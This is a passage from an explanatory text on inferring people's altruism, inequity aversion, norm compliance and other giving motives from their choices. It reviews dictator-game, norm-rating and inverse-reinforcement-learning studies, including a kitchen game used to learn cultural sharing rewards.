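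DellaVigna, List and Malmendier applied the idea to charity in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). Fundraisers went door to door, and some households received advance notice of the visit. People who enjoy giving should then make sure to be home, while those who give because they dislike refusing someone in person should stay away. The economists estimated altruism and social pressure separately by comparing households that were warned with those that weren't. Mara's calendar might contain similar evidence, for instance if she tends to be out of the office when a collection has been announced.

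### Adding an option to take money

In an ordinary dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) and Bardsley's *Dictator game giving* (2008) report experiments that also let dictators take money from the recipient. Fewer people gave anything when they had this option.

Someone with a fixed reward over payoffs should not be affected this way. If Mara prefers 50 each to keeping 100, she should still prefer it when she could also take 20 of Jon's own money. The softmax formula makes the stricter prediction that adding an option lowers the probability of every old one but doesn't change the odds between an even split and keeping everything, as long as their rewards stay the same. If those odds change, either the rewards depend on the menu or the formula is wrong for this person.

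Norm compliance can explain the change. Once theft is possible, keeping one's bonus may look neutral by comparison, so the team's rating of it might rise from −1 to 0. Keeping then scores 100 for the norm-following Mara, more than the 80 for an even split, and she stops giving. Social image can explain the change just as well, since someone who could have taken Jon's money and didn't looks better than someone who gave him nothing when taking wasn't possible. Participants may also infer from the menu what the experimenter expects, and think they are supposed to give if every option except one is a gift.

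### What people approve of and what they do

A program needs the ratings to predict what a norm follower will do. Krupka and Weber obtain them by paying people to match the answer most others in their group give, so that they report the group's view and not their own. Krupka and Weber then use these ratings to predict other participants' choices.

*A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) compared such ratings with choices in four experiments with 575 participants. In the task, two people each earned between 2 and 10 points, each point worth one Swiss franc. One of them could then take a bonus of 2, 4 or 6 points, but this left the other with nothing. If she refused, both kept their earnings.

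In the first experiment, 75 people rated how appropriate these acts were on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing the bonus averaged 0.82 and taking it averaged 0.26. In the second, 70 other people made the choice for real money, and they refused the bonus only 33 percent of the time. Some never refused it, and others always did.

People still took the bonus more often in situations where raters were more lenient about taking it, and average ratings accounted for 77 percent of the variation in average choices. A person's own ratings predicted that person's choices much less well. In the third experiment, 72 people did both tasks, and the correlation between how acceptable a person found taking the bonus and how often that person refused it was −0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, which had 358 participants, the correlation was −0.36.

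Lugrin and colleagues conclude that knowing a norm does not guarantee following it. This is compatible with Krupka and Weber's formula, in which people share the same ratings of acts but differ in the weight γ they put on those ratings. Someone with a γ of 0 can rate acts as everyone else does and still take every bonus.

Other results suggest that the ratings don't fully explain the choices. Raters were influenced by both the total payoff and how much the worse-off person had, while people making choices responded to the total but not detectably to the worse-off person's share. The description of the choice also affected ratings more than choices. In some trials, taking the bonus destroyed the other person's points. In others, with identical payoffs, a lottery had already destroyed the points and taking the bonus meant not restoring them. Raters judged destroying the points about 7 percent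 more harshly than not restoring them, but the rates at which people did each differed by only 2.5 percentage points.

To describe individuals, Lugrin and colleagues extended Charness and Rabin's reward function. The advantage of refusing the bonus over taking it is

ΔU = bias + γμ·min(pA, pB) + γ(1 − μ)(pB − δb) − (1 − γ)δb

Here pA and pB are the points that the chooser and the other person earned, and b is the bonus. The bias is an inclination to refuse whatever the stakes, and γ is the weight on benefiting others as opposed to oneself. The number μ runs from 0 for someone who wants the largest total to 1 for someone who wants to protect the worse-off person, and δ can shrink the value of a bonus that requires destroying someone's points.

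Suppose two people have a bias of 0, a γ of 0.7 and a δ of 1. They have each earned 10 points and can take a bonus of 6, which would cost the other person 4. For the one with a μ of 0, refusing scores 0.7 × (4 − 6) − 0.3 × 6 = −3.2, so they take the bonus. For the one with a μ of 1, refusing scores 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so they refuse. If the bonus would cost the other person 10 points instead, both refuse.

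Lugrin and colleagues used the fitted parameters to sort people into four types. All four types gave similar ratings, so their beliefs about the norm do not explain how they differed.

| Type | Share | Typical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally selfish | 20% | Takes the bonus whatever the stakes |
| Cost-sensitive | 25% | Often refuses, but less often as the bonus grows |
| Efficiency-sensitive | 39% | Refuses when the other person would lose more than the bonus is worth |
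| Harm-sensitive | 16% | Refuses unless the other person would lose little |

### When other people's behavior changes

The fourth experiment tested how these types respond to a change in the norm. After a round of choices and ratings, participants guessed how 11 people from the third experiment had behaved or what they had approved of, and then saw the true answers. The researchers had picked each group of 11 for being especially generous, selfish, strict or lenient. Each participant saw only one group, then repeated the original tasks.

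Refusals rose by 6.5 percentage points among people who saw generous choices and by 5.4 among those who saw strict ratings. They fell by 10.7 points among people who saw selfish choices but by only 2.8 among those who saw lenient ratings. The lenient ratings also did not make participants significantly more lenient. Their small effect on choices may mean that participants found them unconvincing, rather than that approval matters less than conduct.

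The unconditionally selfish did not detectably change their choices after any of this. Cost-sensitive and efficiency-sensitive people adjusted to everything except lenient ratings. Harm-sensitive people changed only after seeing others act selfishly, when their refusals fell by 19.1 points, about twice the average fall among the other types. (They were already refusing so often that generous examples could hardly have raised their rate, just as selfish examples could hardly have lowered the rate of people who always took the bonus.)

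Before the change, a program would have given the harm-sensitive people the highest altruism weights. But their refusals fell without any change in payoffs, so a fixed concern for the other person's points cannot explain the drop. Some of their generosity seems to have depended on believing that others were generous too. If Mara works in a generous team, her assistant could also mistake this kind of generosity for a fixed concern for others.

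People can also pick up a motive from one other person. Researchers tested this with 200 people who received offers to divide money. If they rejected an offer, both sides got nothing. As usual, people seldom rejected offers that favored them. They then accepted or rejected offers on behalf of somebody else, and learned after each decision what that person would have wanted. For half of the participants, this person objected to getting more than the other side as well as to getting less. When these participants decided for themselves again, they rejected offers that gave them 90 out of 100 about 12 percentage points more often than before, and offers that gave them 70 about 9 points more often. The other half had decided for somebody who objected only to getting less, and they showed no such change.

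A model in which participants inferred the other person's guilt and envy fitted their learning better than one in which they memorized the right response to each offer. They seem to have done something like inverse reinforcement learning and then partly adopted the preferences they inferred. They also came to rate favorable offers as less fair, so they may have acquired a dislike of having more than the other person, or revised their view of what is acceptable and acted on that. Either change would raise Fehr and Schmidt's guilt parameter.

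Most methods for fitting a reward function assume that the person's motive stays the same throughout the record. Suppose Mara's guilt is 0.4 at first and rises to 0.6 after a few months with a colleague who refuses unfair advantages. She keeps her whole bonus in the early months and gives half in the later ones. A program that averages the two values gets 0.5. At that value every gift up to half is equally good, so the average describes her badly in both periods. Estimating guilt separately for each period would reveal the change, if the assistant had enough decisions from each.

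### A rule that she has made her own

Suppose Mara moves from the sharing team to the earners-keep team and still gives a colleague half of a bonus that nobody else knows about. The table rules out both social image and norm compliance as her motive, but only if she follows the rule of her current team. After years on the old team, she may have internalized its rule, meaning that she has adopted it as her own value and follows it without thinking about who approves.

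An internalized norm is the hardest motive to distinguish from altruism because it doesn't need an audience and isn't affected by the new team's ratings. Asking Mara may not help, since she could sincerely believe she shares because she cares about her colleagues.

Norms also tend to account for the other person's interests. Lugrin and colleagues found that raters judged taking the bonus more harshly when the other person lost more, and more leniently when the bonus was larger. Someone with a fixed altruism weight would likewise be less willing to take the bonus in the first case and more willing in the second. In Lugrin and colleagues' model, a simple rule against taking bonuses would appear in the bias term, which doesn't vary with the stakes. But a rule that depends on how much the other person loses would raise γ and look like concern for others.

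We can separate the two by changing something that affects what an altruist would do but not what the rule requires. If Jon already has 100, the altruistic Mara keeps her bonus, but a Mara whose rule is to split bonuses evenly still gives him 50. The firm could also offer to give Jon 30, at no cost to Mara, if she agrees. An altruistic Mara would agree, but a rule about splitting bonuses gives her no reason to agree or refuse.

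This works only if the assistant knows what the rule covers. If the old team's rule was to share with people who have less, Mara would keep her bonus when Jon is rich, as an altruist would. The assistant would need the old team's ratings for that situation, because the new team has a different rule. The broader the rule, the fewer situations there are in which following it and altruism lead to different choices. If Mara has internalized a rule to count other people's interests as heavily as her own, she will always choose as an altruist would. If her generosity faded after some years among colleagues who keep their money, that would suggest it had depended on the old custom, but concern for others might also weaken in selfish company.

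## Fitting the motives to behavior

Once Mara's record includes situations where the motives predict different gifts, an assistant can use it to estimate the probability of each motive. Suppose the assistant starts each of the five motives at 0.2, and Mara can give Jon 0, 25 or 50. Each motive predicts one of these gifts. The assistant assumes that she makes the predicted gift 80 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent of the time. After every gift, it multiplies each motive's probability by the probability of that gift under that motive, then rescales the five results to add up to 1.

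Mara first gives Jon 50 in front of the team. All five motives predict this, so each keeps its probability of 0.2. She then gives him 50 when nobody else will find out. The social image motive predicts that she would give nothing, so its probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 4 × 0.8) = 0.03, and each of the other four rises to 0.24.

In another private split, the firm triples her gift and she gives 25, which leaves both of them with 75. Inequity aversion predicts this gift, while altruism and reciprocity predict 50. Norm compliance predicts 50 if the team's rule is to hand over half the money, and 25 if the rule is to end up with equal amounts.

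| Motive | Start | After the public 50 | After the private 50 | After the tripled 25, rule is "half the money" | After the tripled 25, rule is "equal outcomes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Reciprocity | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Social image | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Norm compliance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

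Under the first rule, the assistant would be fairly confident that Mara dislikes inequality, but under the second it could not tell inequity aversion from norm compliance. Both rules fit every even split on the team's record because handing over half produces equal outcomes unless the rate changes. An assistant that doesn't know which rule applies should split the 0.2 for norm compliance between the two versions, which leaves it with 0.55 for inequity aversion and 0.31 for norm compliance.

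The result also depends on the assumed noise. If Mara makes the predicted gift only half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the same three gifts bring the probability of inequity aversion to only 0.36, even with the "half the money" rule. Each motive here is also a single fixed reward function, but people differ in how much they care about others or dislike unequal payoffs, so practical methods estimate the weights on these concerns as well.

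### Estimating how much each motive weighs

In Stanley and colleagues' model, an observer has a probability distribution over another person's weights instead of a list of five motives, and updates it in the same way after each choice.

In the main experiment, 73 students met online in groups of four to eight and took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices. Each choice was between two allocations, such as 5 points for the chooser and 1 for the other person, or 3 each. The computer drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. Because the total varies, the option that gives the other person more is not always the one with the smaller gap between the two people's payoffs.

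The researchers then compared 526 reward functions. They generated these by switching 17 features on or off, for instance whether altruism has a term of its own, whether envy and guilt have separate weights, and whether the terms are curved. They ranked the functions by a score called BIC, which adds a charge for every parameter to a measure of how badly the function fits. The winner has seven parameters:

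U(A) = V·(own_A − own_B)^p + W·(other_A − other_B)^q − a·max(other_A − own_A, 0)^s − b·max(own_A − other_A, 0)^s

On average, the weight on the person's own payoff (V) was 0.68, the altruism weight (W) was 0.05, envy (a) was 0.02 and guilt (b) was 0.26. The exponents p, q and s, which curve the terms, averaged 0.83, 1.34 and 1.38. Among the classic formulas, Andreoni and Miller's ranked highest, at 255th, while Fehr and Schmidt's ranked 292nd.

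Stanley and colleagues report that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure is the average of 30 participants' individual ratios, excluding people with negative weights. Such an average can be misleading, because two people with ratios of 1 and 17 average 9 even though the first cares about the other person as much as about herself. For the same 30 participants, the weight on their own payoff averaged 75.5 percent of the two weights combined, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3 to 1.

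The ratio also depends on the stakes, because the exponents differ. With the average weights and exponents of all 73 participants, a person's own payoff counts about 14 times as much as the other person's when each payoff changes by 1 point, but about 7 times as much when each changes by 4 points.

### What the observers expected

The students' predictions show what they believed about each other before seeing any choices. They correctly expected self-interest to dominate. The weights fitted to their predictions were 0.20 for envy and −0.04 for guilt, so they apparently expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead. The weights fitted to people's actual choices showed the opposite. The students also showed little sign of projecting their own preferences onto others, since the weights fitted to a person's choices were almost unrelated to those fitted to her predictions.

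A separate experiment suggests that people update beliefs of this kind gradually. Its 83 participants predicted the choices of four programmed characters: one utilitarian, one selfish, one competitive and one masochistic. The continuous model had a total misfit of 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that never learned and about 8,470 for the best of more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a few types.

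The observers' mistake about envy and guilt is less certain than it looks. With all exponents at 1, the winning formula has the same four-parameter equivalence that made Mara indistinguishable from Nadia, except that envy and guilt shift by twice as much as the other two weights, because the formula counts each payoff difference once in each option's score. With those exponents, the average chooser values a unit for the other person at about 0.32 of her own units when she is ahead, and about 0.06 when she is behind. The observers' average beliefs imply 0.28 and 0.08. They expected nearly the same trade-offs, but the fits divided those trade-offs differently between altruism, envy and guilt.

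### How much depends on the exponents

The choosers' average weights for V, W, a and b were (0.68, 0.05, 0.02, 0.26). With exponents of 1, a person with weights of (0.56, 0.17, 0.26, 0.02) would make exactly the same choices, even though the altruism weight is more than three times as large and the envy and guilt weights are swapped. For example, in a choice between 5 for oneself and 1 for the other person, or 3 each, both sets of weights score the unequal option 1.48 points higher.

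The fitted exponents of 0.83, 1.34 and 1.38 break this tie. The unequal option now leads by 0.40 points for the first woman and by 0.99 for the second. With σ at 1, they choose it 60 and 73 percent of the time. Even if a program knew the exponents, it would typically need about 75 such choices to tell the two women apart at odds of 20 to 1. Each participant made about 60 choices, most of them less informative than this one, and the program had to estimate the exponents from the same choices.

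A linear formula that gives envy and guilt their own weights can identify the sum of those weights but not which is larger, although Stanley and colleagues write that the two are separately identifiable. The winning formula can therefore separate altruism from inequity aversion only because it is curved. When the choices favor no particular set of weights, a small penalty in the fitting program can also influence the answer by pulling V towards 1 and the other three weights towards 0.

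The researchers used a linear formula to check their finding that guilt exceeds envy. They compared an envious agent, with an a of 0.75 and a b of 0.25, to a guilt-heavy agent with these numbers reversed, and tried both with many values of V and W. The guilt-heavy agent fitted better when V was high and W was low, as they were in most participants' estimates, and the envious agent fitted better when V was low and W was high. But every guilt-heavy agent behaves exactly like some envious agent with a lower V and a higher W, so the comparison would produce this pattern whichever motive people had.

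For many participants, the exponents may not help. A second formula described 37 of the 73 better than the winning formula. It applies the same exponent to every payoff and then measures gains, losses and gaps on the curved scale. The exact tie returns on that scale, so for someone who follows this formula, no number of choices would separate altruism from envy and guilt.

The ranking of formulas is also open to question. The researchers fitted separate weights for each participant but penalized each formula for only one person's parameters. AIC, a similar score in which lower is better, adds 2 points per parameter to twice the misfit. If it counted the parameters fitted for all 73 people, the winning seven-parameter formula would score about 6,073 and the best four-parameter formula about 5,899. The simpler formula still has an altruism weight, but it treats gaps in both directions alike,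 so it cannot show whether guilt exceeds envy.

The choices indicate that people gave up more for someone worse off than themselves than for someone better off. Stanley and colleagues suggest calling this conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level. That description doesn't depend on how much of the giving the fit attributes to altruism and how much to guilt.

The same ambiguity affects their finding that about a third of choosers put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, since a somewhat negative W and a positive W with more envy can often explain the same choices. Some participants may also have been competing or retaliating, since they played for points and received course credit, had eight seconds per choice and knew they might meet again.

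### When the program must also learn what people want

The students' payoffs were visible on the screen, but in an office, a program often has no data on what each person wants for herself. Suppose Mara tidies a shared client file every evening and Jon uses it the next day. She may like tidy files, or she may care about Jon, who gets more done when the file is tidy.

Villin and Dimitrakakis try to infer both things at once. In their model, each agent i has a reward of its own, r, and an altruism weight, w. In a group of n agents, its full reward is

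R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + (w_i/(n − 1))·Σ r_k(s, a_k)

where s is the state, a_i is the agent's action and the sum runs over the other members of the group. With a weight of 1, an agent values the average reward of the others as much as its own. The theory assumes that each agent chooses noisily, by the softmax formula, among actions whose value depends on what the others do. When everybody's behavior fits everybody else's in this way, the group is in what economists call a quantal response equilibrium.

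If Mara works only with Jon, several explanations fit what she does in the evenings equally well. She may get 2 points from a tidy file and have an altruism weight of 0. Or she may get nothing from it herself and have a weight of 0.5, while Jon gets 4 points from it. Even if the program were given all the altruism weights, potential shaping would leave each agent's own reward ambiguous.

Watching Mara with a second partner can help identify her motive. When she works with Nadia, who never opens the file, Mara will keep tidying it if she likes tidy files but stop if she was doing it for Jon. A new partner also changes what happens after each of Mara's actions, much like the second environment in Cao and colleagues' theorem. Using this information requires knowing what Jon and Nadia want, so the program also needs data on each of them with more than one partner.

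### The rank condition

Villin and Dimitrakakis give a precise test of whether two groups are different enough. For each action a the agent can take, let T_a be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states, given how the other group members behave. The program computes I − γT_a for each action, where I is the identity matrix and γ is the weight on the next period. It stacks the first group's matrices in one column, does the same for the second group, and puts the two columns side by side.

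With S states, the combined matrix has 2S columns, one for each state's value in each group. The condition is that its rank equals 2S − 1, the highest possible. The one missing dimension corresponds to adding a constant to all the values, which never affects behavior. If the second partner behaves exactly like the first, the second half of the matrix repeats the first half and the rank is at most S, so watching the new pair adds no information.

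The theorem covers n + 1 agents who play in groups of n, with each agent observed in two groups. If every agent's two groups meet the rank condition, unlimited data determine every altruism weight exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. With pairs, for example, the program could watch Mara with Jon, Mara with Nadia, and Jon with Nadia.

For a wrong altruism weight to go undetected, the program would have to compensate by changing the values of states, the agent's own reward or the rewards of the others. The proof's argument that none of these changes works in both groups covers each one separately, but not a mixture of all three. The result also requires partners whose rewards vary from state to state, since an agent can't show altruism if its partners are equally well off in every state.

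A modeller usually can't check the rank condition, because that requires knowing exactly how the agents behave and how noisy they are. Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend collecting data from whatever groups are available and using Bayesian inference to show how much uncertainty remains.

### Altruism with a delay

In this model, an agent's altruism affects its choices only through later states. All agents act at the same time, and each agent's own reward depends only on the current state and its own action. Mara's action therefore cannot change Jon's reward in the same step. His current reward adds the same amount to the score of each action she could take, so it does not affect her choice.

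A bonus split fits the model only if Mara's gift changes Jon's balance and he enjoys the money in the next step. This makes the estimated altruism weight sensitive to the discount factor γ, which the method takes as known. A gift that benefits Jon by 4 points next month is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8 points to Mara if γ is 0.9 and her altruism weight is 0.5, but it is worth the same if γ is 0.6 and the weight is 0.75. A program that overestimates Mara's patience may therefore underestimate how much she cares about Jon.

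### Fitting the behavior first

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two ways to fit the model. The direct one takes a candidate set of rewards and weights, computes the equilibrium it implies, and calculates how likely the recorded actions are in that equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium for every candidate is slow, and the method assumes that people are in equilibrium.

Their preferred method starts with the behavior itself. For each group, the program estimates how often each agent takes each action in each state, and draws several plausible versions of this behavior from a posterior distribution. It then considers candidate rewards and altruism weights. For each candidate, it computes how the agents would respond to one another under the softmax formula, and measures how far the estimated behavior departs from that response. The probability of a candidate is proportional to

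(prior probability) × exp(−c·gap)

where the gap is the largest departure of any agent and c sets how close to optimal the modeller expects people to be. With c at 10, a candidate with a gap of 0.1 is about 55 times as probable as one with a gap of 0.5, if they were equally probable before. The method averages over the plausible versions of the behavior and over different amounts of noise. Its prior treats all altruism weights from −5 to 5 as equally likely.

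The researchers tested both methods on randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, and also tested the preferred method on a simulated kitchen. An error of 1 in the table is equivalent to random guessing. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL, a method by other researchers, to estimate altruism weights, but it learns from only one group.

| Method | Groups observed | Altruism error, random games | Altruism error, kitchen | Error in the partner's outcome, kitchen |
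|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior first | Several | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Behavior first | One | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| Direct | Several | 0.040 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Direct | One | 0.059 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MAMQL | One | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.450 |

All methods received the same total amount of data, so the improvement from 0.352 to 0.024 came from the variety of groups. But the direct method did well with a single group, at 0.059. The simulated agents behaved exactly as this method assumes, and its prior may have resolved some of the ambiguity. It was less reliable in four-player games, where inference from one group was very difficult and five groups helped considerably. Adding groups does not always help, because the total amount of data is fixed and each group then contributes less.

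### A kitchen partner with the wrong idea

The simulated kitchen had three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One wanted to deliver dishes, one wanted to cook and the third wanted both. All had altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or mildly hostile and might block each other's way to the pot. After learning from 1,000 recorded shifts, the program replaced one chef with an artificial partner. This partner pursued the replaced chef's estimated reward plus the remaining chef's estimated reward multiplied by an altruism weight, which the researchers varied from −8 to 8.

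When the program had watched all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well at each setting as with a partner that knew everyone's true rewards. With rewards learned by MAMQL, raising the altruism weight did not help the remaining chef and sometimes left that chef worse off.

The researchers set the partner's altruism weight themselves, so a wrong estimate of the chefs' altruism could not have directly caused this failure. The error was in the program's estimate of what the chefs wanted for themselves. For example, if the program misclassifies a chef's hostility towards a colleague as a preference for standing by the pot, a partner that gives more weight to that chef's estimated reward may get in the way. Separating altruism from an agent's own reward matters here mainly because each distorts the estimate of the other.

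The altruism error of 0.008 is also large relative to the range of the chefs' true weights. If random guessing means drawing a weight between −5 and 5, the error corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, which is as wide as that whole range. Assuming every chef was perfectly selfish would have given a lower error, about 0.0025. In the random games, where the weights varied much more, the typical miss would be about 0.6 with several groups and 2.4 with one.

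None of these agents were people. The model assumes that each agent knows what the others want and has the same altruism weight towards everyone, and it leaves out the other four motives. Leaving them out is a particular problem when the method relies on changing the group. Watching Mara with Nadia instead of Jon also changes who in the group has helped her, who sees what she does and perhaps which custom applies. If Mara reciprocates help and only Jon has helped her, she would be generous to him and not to Nadia. The program allows her only one weight for both, so it could fit the difference only by changing its estimates of what Mara, Jon or Nadia wants.

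### Inferring a shared rule

The same Bayesian approach can include the other motives. Stanley and colleagues point out that any model that turns parameters into choice probabilities can be run in reverse to infer the parameters from choices. In the natural model of norm compliance, the whole team shares the parameters for the rule, and each colleague has her own altruism weight and degree of concern for doing what is appropriate.

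The behavior of Mara's colleagues is then evidence about her. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her team has a rule of equal sharing. Without a rule, each colleague would share a private bonus equally 40 percent of the time for reasons of her own. With a rule, each would do so 90 percent of the time. If all five colleagues share equally, the odds of a rule rise by a factor of (0.9/0.4)^5, or about 58, and its probability rises to 87 percent.

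This calculation treats the colleagues' private reasons as independent. If their manager hired all of them for their generosity, the assistant may learn little more from the five splits than from one, in which case the probability of a rule rises only to 20 percent. A colleague who shares every bonus but is otherwise selfish, such as one who never helps with work or contributes to a collection, would be better evidence of a rule. An arbitrary detail, such as everyone sharing on the day the bonus arrives, would also point to a rule, because concern for others gives people no reason to choose the same day.

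Even if there is a rule, Mara may share for another reason. The assistant also has to know what the rule requires when the firm triples a gift. It could watch her colleagues, but one who gives 25 might be following an "equal outcomes" rule or might dislike inequality herself. Asking the team to rate how appropriate each gift is, as Krupka and Weber did, would separate what people consider appropriate from what they want. If the team rates 50 as the right gift, the assistant can return to 0.72 for inequity aversion. If the team chooses 25, inequity aversion and norm compliance both stay at 0.44.

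### Checking the fitted model

A common way to test a model is to hide some of the data, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden part. Whether this test can distinguish two motives depends on which choices the modeller hides. If the assistant hides a random tenth of Mara's public splits, the altruism and social image models predict them equally well, but if it fits both models to her public splits and hides the private ones, their predictions differ. With the probabilities from the start of this section, ten private gifts of 50 favor altruism over image by about a billion to one.

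The kitchen simulation is a test of this kind, because the researchers learned from selfish and hostile chefs, then checked behavior at altruism levels no chef had shown. Stanley and colleagues ranked their formulas on the same choices they had used to fit them. Their BIC score discourages needless complexity, but it doesn't test whether a person's weights carry over to a situation with different features, such as an audience.

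A modeller should also check whether the method can recover known weights. Stanley and colleagues created 73 artificial choosers, gave each 60 games and fitted the winning formula to their choices. True and recovered values correlated at 0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, but only 0.39 for the exponent on one's own payoff and 0.37 for the exponent on gaps.

The researchers drew the artificial choosers' parameters evenly from the whole permitted range (0.02 to 2 for exponents). Many of these choosers therefore had strongly curved rewards, which makes altruism easier to separate from envy and guilt. Recovery would probably be worse for people whose exponents are close to 1. They also repeated the test with artificial choosers based on the real participants, and recovered the average altruism and guilt weights with little bias. A harder test would measure how often the program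 can distinguish two people whose weights differ but whose choices are nearly the same.

The procedure also identified the correct formula among the 526 once each artificial person had played more than 76 games. But none of the 526 formulas includes a term for an audience, an earlier favor or a rule, so generosity for any of these reasons would still be classified as altruism or guilt. The modeller therefore has to fit rival motives to the same data and report all those that fit about equally well.

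A Bayesian program's probabilities always add up to 1, so comparing candidate motives only with each other can't show that all of them are wrong. Suppose Mara gives Jon 25 in ten private splits at the ordinary rate. The five motives predict either 0 or 50, so each assigns every gift of 25 a probability of 0.1, and the assistant's probabilities don't change. A model in which she picks one of the three possible gifts at random would make the ten gifts about 170,000 times as likely. The assistant should include such a model as a baseline and look for a missing candidate if the baseline fits better. Here the missing candidate could be an altruist who weights Jon's payoff a third as heavily as her own, since she would give 25 every time.

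## A reward learned from people helping in a kitchen game

Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the altruism weight of each chef in their simulated kitchen, so they could check the program's estimates. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to 300 people whose motives are unknown, using their play in a similar game. The researchers wanted to find out whether an AI agent could learn a cultural group's typical degree of altruism by observing its members, and then act on it in a new task.

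### The game

The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef 10 points. The chef on the right must walk much farther for onions than the chef on the left. The left chef can put an onion on a bridge between the two halves for the other to take, but this leaves less time to cook. Both scores are always on the screen.

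Each participant played three rounds with a partner who, unknown to them, was a bot. In the first round the participant had the easier left side. Whenever the bot walked past the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help. In the second round the participant had the harder side, and the bot either shared onions or never did, at random. In the third round the participant returned to the left.

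All participants lived in the United States; 190 identified as white and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino group to share more. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and white participants shared 0.14. Sharing varied far more within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, than between the groups, and the gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants whom the bot had helped shared roughly twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others shared about as much as before.

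Oliveira and colleagues also found that men shared more than women, and that this effect was twice as large as the effect of cultural group. About 48 percent of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22 percent of the white participants. If the two effects simply add up, the gender imbalance accounts for at least a third of the gap between 0.24 and 0.14. The Latino group still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender. But the IRL program learned from each group's data without that adjustment, so part of the difference between the two learned rewards may come from gender.

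### From onions to a reward

The program learned only from the first round. The researchers cut the recordings into short segments, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 segments, 476 (16 percent) ended at the bridge.

They described each moment of play with 18 numbers. Fourteen give the position and orientation of the participant's chef. The other four indicate whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the participant's chef has an onion and whether the other chef has one. A small neural network turns the 18 numbers into a reward.

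The training method, maximum entropy IRL, extends the softmax formula from single choices to whole sequences of moves. The program starts with an arbitrary reward, trains an artificial chef to pursue it, and compares how often the chef and the people reach each situation. It then raises the reward for situations that people reach more often than the chef does, lowers it for the others, and repeats. The researchers trained one reward on each cultural group. For comparison, they trained a third on only the segments that ended at the bridge and a fourth on only those that ended at the pot.

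To compare the four learned rewards, the researchers divided the average reward per step on the way to the bridge by the average on the way to the pot. This sharing ratio was highest for the reward trained only on sharing, followed by the Latino group's, the white group's and the reward trained only on cooking. Even the cooking-only reward has a ratio above zero, because some features, such as carrying an onion, contribute to the reward on both paths. The ratio can therefore rank the groups, but it is not an altruism weight.

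The learned reward also describes the group rather than its individual members. If every participant shared one onion in six, or if one participant in six shared every onion and the rest shared none, about the same proportion of segments would end at the bridge, so the program would learn much the same reward.

The researchers then rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, more in two and about as many in one. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Like Andreoni and Miller's token values, the layouts change how much the giver gives up to help. But only artificial agents played in the new layouts, so it is unknown whether the two groups of people would have ranked the same way.

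### From onions to money

The last test involved donating money instead of cooking. The trained agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the trained agent can donate 1 unit to the other. Every 6 to 10 steps, the trained agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2.

The researchers translated two kitchen features into this task by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". Having the resource means having a balance above zero. At each step, the agent earns 1 point if it has money and w points if the other agent does, and it loses 1 point if its own balance falls to zero. The value of w came from the kitchen game and was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the white group.

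Running out of money for one step therefore lowers the agent's reward by 2 points, and keeping the other agent above zero for one more step raises it by w. Donating a unit that achieves this is worthwhile if it raises the agent's own risk of a step at zero by less than w/2. That limit is 13.5 percentage points for the agent trained on Latino participants and 4 for the one trained on white participants. The former donated more often, as these limits suggest, and both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The agent trained on Latino participants still donated more often when Oliveira and colleagues doubled the length of the task or changed the expenses.

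### Why participants may have shared

The positive value on "other agent has onion" looks like altruism, since it rewards something good happening to the other chef, but it may partly reflect what the bot happened to be doing when people decided to share. The feature is also on when the bot carries an onion it fetched itself. Each segment ends when the participant puts the onion down, before the bot can take it, so any onion the bot carries during a segment must be an earlier one. "Onion on bridge" also had a higher value for Latino participants. That feature is closer to warm glow, because it rewards the gift whether or not anybody uses it, and the researchers did not carry it over to the donation task.

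Participants may also have shared because they disliked the unequal kitchen, where the bot had the longer walk through no fault of its own. Oliveira and colleagues note that the game involves fairness as well as altruism, and suggest that the learned rewards may implicitly capture both. Someone who wanted the two chefs to make as many soups as possible between them could also share, since an onion on the bridge saves the bot a long trip.

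Some participants in the kitchen may have shared because the bot called for help, and would have ignored a silent bot with the same long walk. In *The Power of Asking*, Andreoni and Rao (2010) had people divide $10 with a recipient and varied which of the two could speak. Giving rose whenever the recipient spoke. But Andreoni and Rao think communication works largely by heightening empathy, so the call may have made participants care more about the bot. We can't tell from the record which happened, because the bot called every time it passed the bridge without an onion.

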